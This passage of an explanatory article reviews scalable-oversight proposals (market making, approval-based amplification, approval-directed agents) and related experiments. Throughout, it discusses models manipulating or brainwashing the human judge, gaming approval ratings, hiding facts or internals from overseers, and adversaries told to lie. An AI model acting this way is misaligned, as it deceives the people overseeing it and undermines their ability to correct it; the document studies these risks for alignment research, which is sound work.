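Even if M settles, it may settle on a false answer. The commenter Ofer imagined a first argument that pushes H to an extreme view and also persuades H not to read anything else. Adv would earn a large reward, M's predictions would stop changing, and the run would end as though H had considered every argument. Another reader suggested a cruder version in which the message makes H run out of the room. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same problem.

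Hubinger hoped that a later argument would expose the manipulation, but H has to be willing to read it. If Adv can find a different message that sways H just as strongly the other way, M's answer may depend on which message Adv uses. The design works as intended only if H's final view depends more on the content of the arguments than on which came first.

Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with than tricks. Random errors may cancel out when M learns to predict something close to people's average view, but an error that most people make remains in the average. Training uses H's final view as the correct answer, so it rewards M for reproducing the error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, names systematic human error as a weak point of debate and considers protocol changes that might partly reduce it. Market making depends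 on H's judgement at least as much as debate does.

Hubinger was not sure the answer would be good, even if M predicted exactly what H would believe after hearing everything. He thought it would probably be better than the answer from a debate, but he did not believe this very strongly.

### Questions that take too long

Some questions would take H much longer to settle than any question in training. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it ever since and still disagree on basic points, such as whether it is rational to vote and what stops harmful ideas from spreading when speech is free.

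How M learns to handle such a question depends on when the training runs stop. If each run stops after a fixed number of rounds, M learns to predict what H thinks at that point. On a hard question, H's view may depend mostly on H's background and on which arguments happened to come first. Stopping there would do less harm if H stayed uncertain, but the commenter thought most people would find that difficult. If developers instead wait for M's predictions to settle and throw out the questions that take too long, M never trains on the hardest questions.

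Hubinger intended runs to continue until the predictions settled. He said he could not predict what M would do with a question that needed more time than any in its training, because that depends on how neural networks generalise. The training data might not distinguish between very different models. If every training question settles within 50 rounds, a model that predicts H's belief after 1,000 rounds will perform just as well as one that predicts it after as many rounds as the belief needs to settle. The two models could give different answers to the question about democracy. Hubinger would call the 1,000-round model an inner alignment failure, though he thought the distinction was murky.

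The commenter was worried about urgent decisions, such as whether to accept a system of government run by AI. Hubinger guessed that if developers simply scaled up the methods of the time, M would be deceptive and try to trick the people asking. Otherwise, he expected it to pursue "some weird proxies" for what H would conclude. He hoped people could put off irreversible decisions until they understood more, but accepted that this might not be possible. He presented market making as a promising training target that might make inner alignment easier, but did not think it solved problems like these.

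### Rewarding better decisions

The coin example is a problem because Hubinger's loss rewards Adv for any large change in M's prediction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead reward each copy of the model for how much its addition improved H's decision, minus the cost of the addition. H does not need to know the true value of each decision, which may never become clear.

The number of models that may contribute has to be open-ended. A fixed group could cooperate to raise their total reward, because one model's gain need not be another's loss. Leaving the number open is supposed to prevent this, since another copy might refute them.

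In equilibrium only the first copy speaks, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that it will make what they call an "inextensible" statement. A statement is inextensible if no later copy can profit by adding to it, or if every profitable addition has an answer that leaves the statement secure in the same sense. Debate, which has similar alternating moves and replies, inspired the definition. The first copy picks the inextensible statement that seems most valuable to H when H has heard nothing else. The theorem applies to models that already play perfectly, so it doesn't cover how to train them.

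Their own counterexample shows that perfect play can still hide the truth. In the transit example, suppose H prefers design B, but design A is better and choosing it is worth 1. One fact favours A, a second appears to refute it, and a third shows that the refutation is wrong. The first two facts cost almost nothing to supply, but the third costs 100.

If the first copy mentions the fact in favour of A, the second copy can earn almost 1 by refuting it. A third copy could defend it, but would gain 1 and lose 100, so it stays silent. H goes back to design B and gives the first copy a reward of about −1 for what now looks like bad advice. The first copy does better by saying nothing, so H builds the wrong design without hearing the case for A.

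Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove a limit on how much H can lose this way, based on what it costs to defend the correct information. In this example the limit would be 100, and H loses 1.

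## What have experiments with market making shown?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains M and Adv on Hubinger's losses. The existing trials use language models prompted to act out the roles. In June 2024, Holmes released a notebook with a small trial of this kind using open-weight models. It won a prize on an AI alignment course. Holmes left out the training steps and did not claim to have evaluated whether the proposal works, so the notebook shows only that models of the time could follow the procedure.

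### One model arguing with itself

Gho and colleagues ran a much larger trial, with 16 models and five sets of questions. In each run, the same model played both M and Adv. M stated a claim, its reasoning and a prediction between 0 and 1. Adv read all three and wrote one sentence meant to move the prediction as far as possible. M then made a new prediction, and the exchange repeated until M's predictions settled or it had made ten. The 0.2 threshold for settling is loose, since M can go from 0.45 to 0.5 to 0.6, which changes its answer, and still count as settled.

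One example question in the experiments is whether it is morally wrong to clean the dishes with dishwashing liquid. M predicts 0, which means certainty that the action is acceptable. The prediction can only rise, so Adv can change it only by arguing that the action is wrong. Likewise, a prediction of 0.9 can fall much further than it can rise. Adv's instructions therefore mostly amount to arguing against M's current prediction, which helps if M is wrong and may do harm if M is right.

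The trial's biggest departure from Hubinger's design is that it has no H, so M gives its own opinion and has no verdict to learn from. The trial measures whether a model's answers improve when a copy of the same model argues with it.

### Gains and losses

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge, and Scruples contains real dilemmas from online advice forums. The remaining questions come from two parts of the ETHICS collection, on fairness and basic moral intuitions. The table gives the average change in accuracy from M's first answer to its last, in percentage points.

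| Question set | GPT (5 models) | Qwen3 (7 models) | Llama 3 (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.74 | +6.08 | +5.00 |
| Scruples | +1.19 | +6.05 | +1.14 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +0.99 | +6.67 | +0.89 |
| ETHICS Commonsense | +1.77 | +6.05 | +0.66 |
| ETHICS Justice | −0.31 | +9.99 | −0.86 |

Gho and colleagues report an average change of −1.00 for the GPT models on ETHICS Justice, but their five results average −0.31. The reported figure leaves out GPT-4.1-nano, the only GPT model that improved on those questions. The error remains in a second version of the paper, but it makes little difference because the average is a small loss either way.

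Results varied widely around the averages. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, while the other three Llama models gained an average of 1. Qwen 8B gained between 11 and 18 points on every set. OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models lost up to 3.3 points in eight of their ten results. Outside the Qwen family, 20 of the 45 results were losses.

Gho and colleagues suggest that Qwen did well because its developers trained it heavily in step-by-step reasoning. But OpenAI also trained the gpt-oss models to reason before answering, so this can't be the whole explanation. Gho and colleagues also suggest that medium-sized models benefit most, because small models can't make use of the arguments and large ones have less room to improve. The smallest Qwen model fits this suggestion, since it changed by less than 2 points on every set, but the largest gained 13 points on Scruples, more than any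 smaller Qwen model.

The results are also net figures. If Adv's arguments change 10 of M's answers in every 100 from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the table shows a gain of 5. Someone deciding whether to trust M would want to know both numbers.

Gho and colleagues claim that market making was up to 8 per cent more accurate than debate, though they say in their conclusion that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations. They do not describe the debate procedure or give a table of its results, so readers can't check the 8 per cent figure and should give it little weight.

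### Better arguments or more computation?

M's first answer takes one call to the model, while its last takes at least five and can take 19. The minimum of five is made up of three calls for predictions and two for arguments. Some of the gain may come from this extra computation, regardless of what Adv argues.

Experiments on a different kind of debate, in which several models read each other's answers and revise their own, show how much this can matter. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open-weight models. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three question sets with room for improvement. But having each model answer nine times and taking the most common answer worked as well as debate or better. This voting raised accuracy by 6.9 points on a test of academic knowledge and 8.0 on a test of common sense. These gains are as large as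 most of Qwen's average gains in the market-making trial, although the models and questions were different.

Debate narrowly beat voting in *MADIAVE* (2025), which concerns inferring product attributes that are not stated outright. With ten calls to GPT-4o each, debate reached 87.9 per cent and voting reached 86.7 per cent, but the debaters had to read more text.

Asking a model to reconsider can also change its answer without any new argument. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated this effect from the effect of argument by having some models revise their answers alone and giving others reasoning about unrelated problems. Debate was as accurate as revising alone or less so, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, similarly compared a real argument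 with neutral filler of the same length.

Reconsidering can also make answers worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters refined its own answers over three rounds, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4 to 67.2 per cent. Extra rounds alone don't guarantee a gain, so Adv's arguments may have contributed something in the 2025 trial. Nobody can tell how much without results from a vote and a round of solitary revision for each of the 16 models.

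The trial provides even less evidence about safety. A prompted Adv receives no reward for moving M, and M never learns to discount a misleading argument, so the trial lacked the incentives in Hubinger's design. Adv's prompt also told it to argue "without making up information". Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith and did not explore how the method performs with deceptive agents. They also did not check for myopia. They describe myopic agents as blind to past information, whereas Hubinger meant agents that ignore the later effects of their actions.

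### A market without arguments

The 2026 paper by Begin and colleagues, largely the same team, tests something closer to an ordinary prediction market. Ten copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model each start with 100 dollars and bet on which of two answers to a TruthfulQA question is correct. They see the current prices but not each other's reasoning. Again, nobody trained the models for the task.

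The market probably made no difference to accuracy. Its answer was right 67.6 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 5.2 points, while one copy working alone was right 70.2 per cent of the time. Two other sets of runs with ten honest copies scored 68.0 and 70.4 per cent.

The copies tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors, which would be 0 if they were independent and 1 if they were identical, was about 0.7. Begin and colleagues estimate the number of independent forecasters that N copies are worth as

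N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation),

which gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4. Even 40 copies were worth only about 1.5. Between models from different families, the correlation was about 0.4. This matters for the 2025 trial, because an Adv that is a copy of M will probably share many of M's misconceptions and so fail to challenge them.

Begin and colleagues also told some copies to work against the truth. With one such copy in ten, debate was 74.0 per cent accurate and the market 67.6 per cent. With nine in ten, debate fell to 44.0 per cent and the market to 59.6 per cent. The researchers think misleading arguments in the debate spread faster than the other models could correct them. Hubinger's Adv works entirely through arguments, so his design might share debate's weakness here rather than the market's strength.

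### What an adequate test would need

An adequate test would train M and Adv on Hubinger's two losses, with a separate judge in place of H. The judge has to be weaker than both models, or the test will show nothing about supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Experimenters could use a smaller model as the judge, withhold from the judge a text that M and Adv can read, or give only M and Adv a tool. A model could do most of the judging to save money, but people should judge a sample, since the arguments that fool a model may differ from those that fool people.

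*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) presents software that could serve as a starting point for experiments with market making, which the paper mentions but does not test. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was given arguments about school maths problems from stronger models, some of which had a calculator.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also explain why the judge's accuracy is a poor measure by itself. A judge that believes everything a model says will be very accurate if the model happens to be honest, even though the judge provides no oversight. They instead measure how much better a model scores when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one.

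Adv has no fixed side in market making, so the natural comparison is between M's loss when it favours the true answer and its loss when it favours a false one. Suppose the judge ends up giving the true answer a probability of 0.8. An M that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.54, and an M that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 1.86, so training favours the truth. If the judge ends up at 0.4, the losses are 1.42 and 0.98, and training favours the falsehood. Experimenters should report how often each outcome occurs, especially on questions that the judge gets wrong without help.

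To do so they need to know the right answers, but they must keep those answers out of training, where the judge's final belief has to be the only target. Maths problems with known solutions would work if they are too hard for the judge. So would questions about events that happen after the models' training data ends. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses such events because no model can have memorised the outcomes. Tests of this kind need many questions, since an event given a good forecast of 70 per cent will still fail to happen three times in ten.

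The comparisons need equal budgets. Once trained, M answers in a single call, so most of the cost of market making comes during training. The experimenters should therefore start from the same model and spend the same amount of computation and judging time on each of these alternatives:

- training M to predict the judge's belief with no Adv at all
- training the model on the most common answer among its own repeated attempts
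- training two models to debate in front of the same judge.

They should also let the original model answer by voting over many samples, using as much compute as the other methods used for training. The judge working alone provides a minimum baseline. A common baseline called consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong, is too easy to beat. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), debate beat consultancy on every task, but how it compared with direct answering depended on the task.

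Counting calls to the model would understate the computation required, because the transcripts grow. In the trials by Ferreira and colleagues, debate generated about as much text as voting but processed 3.4 times as many tokens. Some transcripts also grew too long for the models to read in full, and fixing this brought debate level with voting, from 1.8 points behind. Market making transcripts could also grow too long to be read in full.

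Detecting a small difference in accuracy requires testing on many questions. At an accuracy of about 75 per cent, the standard error is about 4 points with 100 questions and 1 point with 2,000. Several of the average gains in the 2025 trial were around 1 point.

The test should also check whether training does what Hubinger expected. If it does, M's first prediction should move closer to the judge's final belief during training, and Adv's rewards should shrink. Runs that start with an M that favours the false answer should still end in the same place as the others. To look for an M that steers Adv, the experimenters could hide M's predictions from Adv in half of the runs. A lower loss but worse answers when Adv can see the predictions would be a sign of steering.

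A first experiment could use the 1,000-coin game from the comments on Hubinger's post, where the right answer is known and small models would be enough. If M converges to the judge's misled estimate in that game, larger experiments would need a different way of training Adv.

Finally, Adv should be free to lie, with cross-examination used in some runs but not others. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that their results assume language models can imitate misaligned behaviour reasonably well when told to. A trained Adv would not have to imitate it, because it would lie whenever it had learned that lying shifts M's prediction.

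## How does approval-based amplification work, and is its goal safe?

In approval-based amplification, Amp(M) rates M's answers, and M learns from those ratings without an adversary. The underlying idea goes back to December 2014, when Paul Christiano proposed building AI systems that do whatever a human overseer would most approve of.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's essay, which the wiki Arbital also hosts as *Approval directed agents*, describes an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, the rating is how good Hugh would judge the action to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, after a few hours' thought. A goal-directed agent would instead pick an outcome and take whatever actions bring it about.

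Arthur does only what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. If Arthur finds a winning chess move that Hugh would consider a blunder, Arthur won't play it. Hugh still benefits, because Arthur predicts most of his ratings instead of asking for them, so one Hugh can oversee many agents. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had far more time, computing power and assistance than the real Hugh could spare. Arthur could even advise Hugh on how to rate. Christiano hoped to start with a simple agent and a simple overseer and improve both together, which was later the aim of amplification.

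His main safety argument was that mistakes would be mild. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work, and Hugh soon notices. An agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error, because Hugh would correct it.

Hugh's ratings have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 0.995 to stopping when the bridge is safe, stopping has the higher expected rating, so Arthur stops.

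In comments on the essay, Christiano explained why Arthur would have little reason to manipulate Hugh. Suppose one action would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, and Hugh always rates a second action 0.1 higher than the first. If the ratings start at 0.5 and 0.6, an agent that wants a high score takes the first action, which raises its rating to 0.7. Arthur compares both actions using ratings from the same Hugh, so he always chooses the second.

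This protection fails if the manipulation also changes which action Hugh prefers. Suppose Hugh would normally rate doing nothing 0.8 and an action that brainwashes him 0.1, but once brainwashed would rate them 0.1 and 0.9. Arthur's choice then depends on how likely it thinks it is to brainwash Hugh. If it puts the chance above about 47 per cent, brainwashing has the higher expected rating. Christiano suggested keeping each action too small to accomplish a takeover on its own, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened.

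Even a description of an action can be manipulative. One reader imagined Arthur searching so many possible actions that it finds one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving it. In approval-based amplification, H must read M's answer before rating it, so a persuasive answer can change the judgement that determines its reward.

### The training loop

Each round of approval-based amplification has four steps:

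1. M reads a question and writes an answer.
2. H reads the answer, asks M any sub-questions that would help to judge it, and gives a rating. H and M together are Amp(M), so this is Amp(M)'s rating.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts M so that answers with high ratings become more likely and answers with low ratings become less likely.
4. The improved M helps H with the ratings in later rounds.

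H can also say which of two answers is better. Hubinger adds the same catastrophe penalty as in his version of imitative amplification. He notes that developers could ask Amp(M) for a single rating that covers both the quality of the answer and the risk.

The rating is a single-step reward, meaning it depends on this answer and not on anything that happens later. A language model writes an answer one word at a time, so the algorithm still has to determine which words led to the rating. In a comment on *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019), the researcher Rohin Shah suggested treating each word as an action with zero reward, except the last, which receives the overseer's rating for the whole answer. M may plan within an answer, but it gets no reward for influencing the next question. Hubinger considers this compatible with a myopic model. A method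 that David Lindner discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025) also uses approval at each step, along with a reward for immediate results.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a city wants to relieve its most crowded bus route, and M could give any of three answers.

| Answer | Amp(M)'s rating | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Run more buses at rush hour | 0.70 | Sound, and what the human would have written |
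| Dig a tunnel | 0.90 | Wrong, because the passenger forecast counts many people twice |
| Retime the traffic lights and move two stops | 0.95 | Best, but no human would have found it |

Imitative amplification trains M to recommend more buses, whereas approval-based amplification trains it to recommend retiming the lights, which is better. People can often recognise a good idea they could not have come up with, and training on approval lets M benefit from that ability.

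If M cannot find the third answer, imitation still produces the sound recommendation to run more buses, but approval now rewards the tunnel. The overseer and the ratings are the same in both cases, so developers would struggle to tell from the ratings alone which case they are in.

Training can favour the tunnel for a while even if M can write all three answers. Suppose M starts out imitating people well and, in 1,000 attempts, recommends buses 900 times, the tunnel 99 times and the lights once. Its average rating is 0.72. In a simple form of policy gradient training, the push towards an answer is proportional to how often M gives it times how far its rating is above average. The first push towards the tunnel is therefore about 77 times as strong as the push towards the lights. With unlimited training M should eventually settle on the lights, but developers who stop too early will get a model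 that recommends the tunnel.

Amplification is supposed to prevent this by making H a better judge. If H asks whether the forecast counts anyone twice and M says that it does, the tunnel's rating might fall to 0.2. But this only works if H thinks of the question and M answers it honestly. M is rewarded for H's approval on that sub-question too, and H might prefer to hear that the forecast is fine.

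Christiano thought debate had an advantage here. In amplification, a mistake deep among the sub-answers may never come up in training, because nobody asks about it. A debater who would benefit from exposing the mistake could steer the discussion towards it.

### What the loop converges to

The long-run result of the loop becomes clear when you write out successive rounds. If Mₙ is again the model after n rounds, and training works perfectly, then

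Mₙ(question) = the answer that gets the highest rating from H consulting Mₙ₋₁.

M₃ therefore gives the answers H likes best after consulting M₂. M₂ gives the answers H likes best after consulting M₁, and M₁ gives the answers H likes best when H has almost no help.

In imitative amplification, you can keep replacing each model with a human until only the humans of HCH are left. This doesn't work in approval-based amplification, because each model searches for the answer that the human below it will approve of. If you replace the models with descriptions of what they do, those searches remain.

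The limit is a tree in which humans alternate with models that maximise approval, with the newest models at the top and the oldest at the bottom. If each human asks two sub-questions, the tree after ten rounds has 1,023 humans, as with imitation, but also 1,023 models.

The final model does not give the answers HCH would rate most highly. The person rating its answers gets help from models that have learned to give answers people like, whereas in HCH that help would come from other people.

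Hubinger thinks it would be very difficult to guarantee that this tree is safe, which is a problem of outer alignment. To assess HCH, you have to predict what people will do with certain instructions, but for the approval tree you also have to predict how a great many powerful models will behave, each maximising the approval of a different part of the tree. If some of them find ways to game the ratings, their false answers will influence the humans above them.

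The argument does not show that the tree is unsafe, because if every human in it could reliably recognise bad answers, the searches would only make the tree more capable. Hubinger's position depends on people being easy to fool, which he considered extremely likely because people game each other's approval all the time.

### Approval as closeness to the human's answer

In a footnote, Hubinger describes how to get HCH back. H decides on an answer before seeing M's, then rates M's answer by how close it is to its own. In the transport example, H writes "run more buses", so that recommendation gets a rating near 1 and the other two get low ratings. M therefore maximises approval by imitating H.

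This removes the reason for using approval, because H also gives a low rating to retiming the lights. It may also leave the danger in place. In an earlier post, Hubinger was sceptical of this approach because H still has to read M's answer before rating it. A sufficiently persuasive answer might convince H that the tunnel is what H had in mind. An automatic measure of distance would avoid this risk, although it might miss what matters about an answer.

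### Effects on training and oversight

Hubinger points out that training on approval directly rewards M for fooling H, which could make M more likely to deceive H in general. M might hide facts during oversight or, if H inspects its internal workings, make them harder to read. That would hurt inner alignment, and it would also hurt training competitiveness, because Amp(M) would take longer to become confident that M is safe. But training M to be helpful might also make Amp(M) a better overseer.

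Hubinger's practical argument for approval was that M might learn more efficiently from H's ratings than from an automatic measure of the distance between M's answer and Amp(M)'s, since judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. A reader of the overview objected that a rating is a single number, whereas a written answer gives M much more to learn from. Hubinger replied that one can often learn more from evaluation than from imitation, citing the success of reinforcement learning over simple copying. He had already acknowledged in the overview that a powerful language model might measure distance well enough to provide a rich signal too.

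The finished system could be more capable than HCH if it produces ideas that no human would have had, or less capable if its ideas only sound good. Developers would soon notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but if the failures take years to show, as they would with the tunnel's passenger numbers, approval-based amplification would look more competitive than it is.

### Hubinger's preference for imitation

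Hubinger's earlier post made a fuller case for imitation. Real models never fully optimise their training objective, but he argued that an outer-aligned objective is less likely to become a bad guide as models get better at optimising it. He thought imitation had a good chance of being outer-aligned because its limit is HCH. He did not think anyone could say the same of approval-based amplification, since nobody knew what its optimum would look like in practice.

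Readers questioned Hubinger's confidence in HCH. One pointed out that human society also consists only of humans, yet often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. Another said that safety means little without some level of ability, because HCH would be trivially safe if its members were told to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger called this a good point and said he had meant that an HCH made of actual people with careful instructions was more likely to be too weak than misaligned.

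Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that worked with him on amplification, had meanwhile switched from imitation to approval. A commenter discussed the change by email with Christiano, Hubinger and the researcher William Saunders, and reported that Saunders, and presumably Christiano, thought approval could be outer aligned too. The commenter did not understand why, and said Saunders had yet to give a fuller argument.

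Christiano objected to imitation, arguing that exactly copying an expert is generally much harder than doing the expert's task. After enough rounds, Amp(M) may be able to do things that M is too small to copy exactly, and an approximate copy may lose whatever made the original good. For example, a robot that copies almost all of the movements a person makes to pick up a glass may still fail to pick it up. A robot rewarded for holding the glass can find a simpler movement of its own.

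The commenter suggested that Amp(M) could simplify its answers to suit M, as a teacher does for a child. It would make the answers harder until M stopped learning well, then try another way. Christiano did not reply to this suggestion in the emails. The method might work for explanations, but some tasks may have no answer that is both simple enough for M and good enough to be useful.

Christiano also doubted that imitation would avoid the hardest problem with approval. To rate M's answer properly, the overseer must know everything M knows that is relevant to the answer, such as the error in the passenger forecast. He thought developers would have to solve this problem in any approach that prevents serious failures, so he saw little benefit in avoiding reinforcement learning.

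### Does imitation need approval anyway?

Saunders, posting as William_S, had argued in 2019 that imitation and approval would produce the same answers if computation were unlimited. If H is free to answer a question in any way, H could have M write a million transport plans, ask Amp(M) to rate each one, and answer with the highest-rated plan. An M that imitates H perfectly will then give the same answer as an M that maximises approval. In the example, the answer "the human would have written" changes from running more buses to retiming the lights if one of the million plans contains that idea, or to digging the tunnel if none does.

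Shah and another researcher, Wei Dai, objected that this was not really imitation, because if H searches only a little out of concern for safety, M should copy that limited search. Saunders replied that imitation allows the unlimited search unless someone rules it out. Developers could tell H to search less, but they would have to work out what a safe limited search looks like, and whether a system restricted to it could still do hard tasks.

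Hubinger's argument for imitation applies to people who solve problems by splitting them up. Saunders agreed that imitation was more likely to be safe when people can do this, which narrows the disagreement considerably. He wanted to use imitation wherever possible and approval only when necessary, but he doubted that imitation would be enough for many problems. For example, he did not know how it could find better ways of splitting up questions than people already use, unless H searched for them and picked the highest-rated ones.

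He also saw ways to make approval safer. An automatic check could reject any answer outside a safe class, and a sceptical human judge could reject anything they did not understand. Both would probably reject some good answers. A sceptical judge might reject an answer like the traffic-light plan, which no human would have thought of.

Wei Dai warned that if some rare answers exploit weaknesses in the overseer, a long enough search will find one, and training will reward it and make it more common. If one answer in a million has this effect, a search through 1,000 answers has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one, but a search through 10 million is almost certain to. William_S agreed and thought the problem affected imitation as well. He hoped the overseer could use more computation on each rating as the search went on, so that it never accepted a bad answer, but said this still had to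 be worked out.

Wei Dai suggested choosing at random from the best answers instead of always taking the highest-rated one. If M chooses from the top 1 per cent, and that group contains all the one-in-a-million answers, M will pick one about once in 10,000 questions. M would lose some quality, since it would usually miss the best answer.

None of these participants had results from training on real tasks to support their side. Saunders preferred approval in human experiments for the practical reason that tasks took fewer people to complete.

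### A reappraisal in 2026

Christiano's original idea of approval-directed agents does not depend on amplification. Later, on Arbital, he grouped these agents with two related designs and called them all "act-based", because they respond to what a user wants done in the short term. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) is an attempt to keep approval-directed agents while rejecting iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the family of training methods that includes imitative and approval-based amplification.

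The author doubts that any of these methods will work very well or produce AI powerful enough to matter much. Years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had complained more broadly, in notes the institute published, that he could not see any one consistent version of Christiano's scheme in which all the parts worked together.

The 2026 post builds on a comparison by the researcher Abram Demski. An agent that wants a high score from its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes, may rewrite the formula. You can avoid this by making the agent use its current formula to judge every plan, including plans to change the formula. Similarly, an agent that wants a high rating from a human may deceive or brainwash the human. If the agent instead judges each plan by what the human thinks of it now, such a plan gets a low rating, since people don't generally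 approve of being brainwashed.

Demski identified two difficulties. First, no real person could judge every plan, because even one human considers millions of plans a year, and an AI's plans may be in terms that people can't read. The AI would therefore have to use a learned model of the human, which might be wrong. Second, the human may not know enough. If the AI considers an experiment in a branch of physics that nobody has discovered, the imagined human has no idea whether it is worth trying. Amplification was meant to deal with this problem by making the overseer more capable, so rejecting amplification leaves it unsolved.

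The author's main contribution is an example from human psychology. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex wants Hugh's approval but would not want to get it by tricking him. Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by the trick, even though it might impress the real Hugh later. The author attributes the pleasant feeling of pride to an innate "Approval Reward" in the human brain and thinks something similar might be possible in an AI with a brain-like design.

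The example makes it more plausible that a capable mind can work this way, at least some of the time. The author concedes that Alex might still trick Hugh if he had strong enough reasons, and says that the post contains no plan for aligning AI.

In replies to the post, one reader doubted that people doing hard intellectual work in fields such as philosophy are motivated much by imagined approval, because they seemed to want the approval of actual people. The author answered that rare cases were enough, because the aim was to find out how brains do this and perhaps engineer something similar. The reader also asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is really good. In approval-based amplification, H's actual ratings provide some correction, though M can game them.

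Another reader wondered whose approval an AI would care about. People seem to want the approval of the whole group they identify with, and a large group of AI copies might come to value one another's approval instead of humans' approval.

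## How were amplification and reinforcement learning to be combined?

Hubinger's other two designs use imitation again, but combine it with reinforcement learning in an environment, which is anything that responds to actions and returns a score, such as a video game or a simulated city. The reinforcement learning is meant to provide what imitation may lack.

Imitation may be a slow way for M to learn. A common criticism is that it gives trivial answers as much weight as important ones. Hubinger expected imitation of human language to be efficient enough for highly cognitive tasks, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. He also thought imitative amplification might struggle with credit assignment on long tasks, which means working out which actions led to a result. For example, if a city changes its bus timetable forty times in a year and passenger numbers rise in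 December, somebody has to work out which changes helped.

In late 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo described a related worry in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*. He conjectured that the most capable AI would need the best available objectives and environments as well as the best algorithms. If so, developers who trained a model from scratch on a safe objective, such as imitating people, would fall behind. If they instead trained the most capable model they could and then retrained it to be safe, it might already have its own goals and learn to hide them. Kokotajlo later softened the claim, because a system that learns by predicting text might not have such goals.

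Christiano replied that he normally imagined training an agent together with a question-answerer that "knows everything the agent knows". Each update would improve both. He thought a question-answerer added afterwards would know less than the agent, so it could not provide a good reward or specify which behaviour would be catastrophic.

Hubinger thought language alone would probably be enough if the first advanced AI's main job was to help build the next one. Another participant doubted that predicting text would be competitive. Hubinger still hoped to avoid a full reinforcement learning objective, so that the limit would remain HCH.

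### What the 2018 experiments trained

Experiments by Christiano and colleagues show how the imitation part works without an environment or a reward. One of their five puzzles amounts to a map of up to 64 places, each with an arrow to the next place. M has to output the place you reach after following the arrows a given number of times, up to 63.

The program that stands in for H has one method for following arrows. To follow 63, it uses M to follow the first 31, uses M again to follow the next 31, and looks up the last arrow itself. M's answers are random at first, but the program can follow two or three arrows without M, so M learns those answers first. The program can then use M to follow 4 to 7 arrows, then 8 to 15, then 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63. M learns to answer all these questions directly, possibly by a quite different method from the program's.

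Errors compound a little here too, because the program needs several correct answers from M at each level.

Christiano and colleagues needed few calls to the program because they trained a second model to imitate how it split questions and combined answers. This model was then used with M to produce M's training examples. Each example took between 3 and 10 calls to both models, but M trained on it about ten times, so the total computation only doubled. To keep training stable, they took the sub-answers from an average of M's recent versions instead of the latest one. They started with puzzles of size 8 and made them larger each time M reached 85 per cent accuracy on its training examples.

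Imitation was not slow in these experiments, but they compared it with another kind of copying rather than with reinforcement learning, and none of the puzzles involved actions with delayed results. Christiano and colleagues left training by reward to future work.

Richard Möhn planned to do some of that work. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he proposed adapting the 2018 code to reinforcement learning and testing what happens when the overseer sometimes fails. Christiano funded the project. Möhn's first report, *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks*, covers a small version without rewards. He thought the experiment gave few insights, but M became more reliable than the overseer it copied. This can happen if the overseer's mistakes are random, because M can't predict them and learns the usual, correct answer. Möhn left alignment research in 2020, apparently without results from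 the reinforcement learning version.

### Rewarding M for what H achieves

In amplification with an auxiliary reinforcement learning objective, H acts in an environment with M's help. Suppose H runs the buses in a simulated city for a day. H asks M where queues will form at eight o'clock, M names the central station, and H sends two more buses there. If waiting times fall, H's score goes up and M receives a reward. M's only actions are its answers to H, who controls the buses.

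M also learns to imitate Amp(M) and to reduce the probability of catastrophe, as judged by Amp(M). Hubinger describes this objective in words and diagrams. Written as a formula, it is roughly

loss(M) = α × (distance between M's answers and Amp(M)'s answers) − β × (reward that Amp(M) earns) + λ × (probability of catastrophe as judged by Amp(M)),

where α, β and λ are weights that the developers choose.

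Suppose M could learn any of three ways of advising H, all of which Amp(M) considers equally safe. Way A earns the most reward, and way C copies Amp(M) exactly. The table leaves out the catastrophe term and sets β, the weight on reward, to 1.

| Way of advising | Reward | Distance from Amp(M) | Loss if α = 0.2 | Loss if α = 1 | Loss if α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.92 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
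| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.78 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
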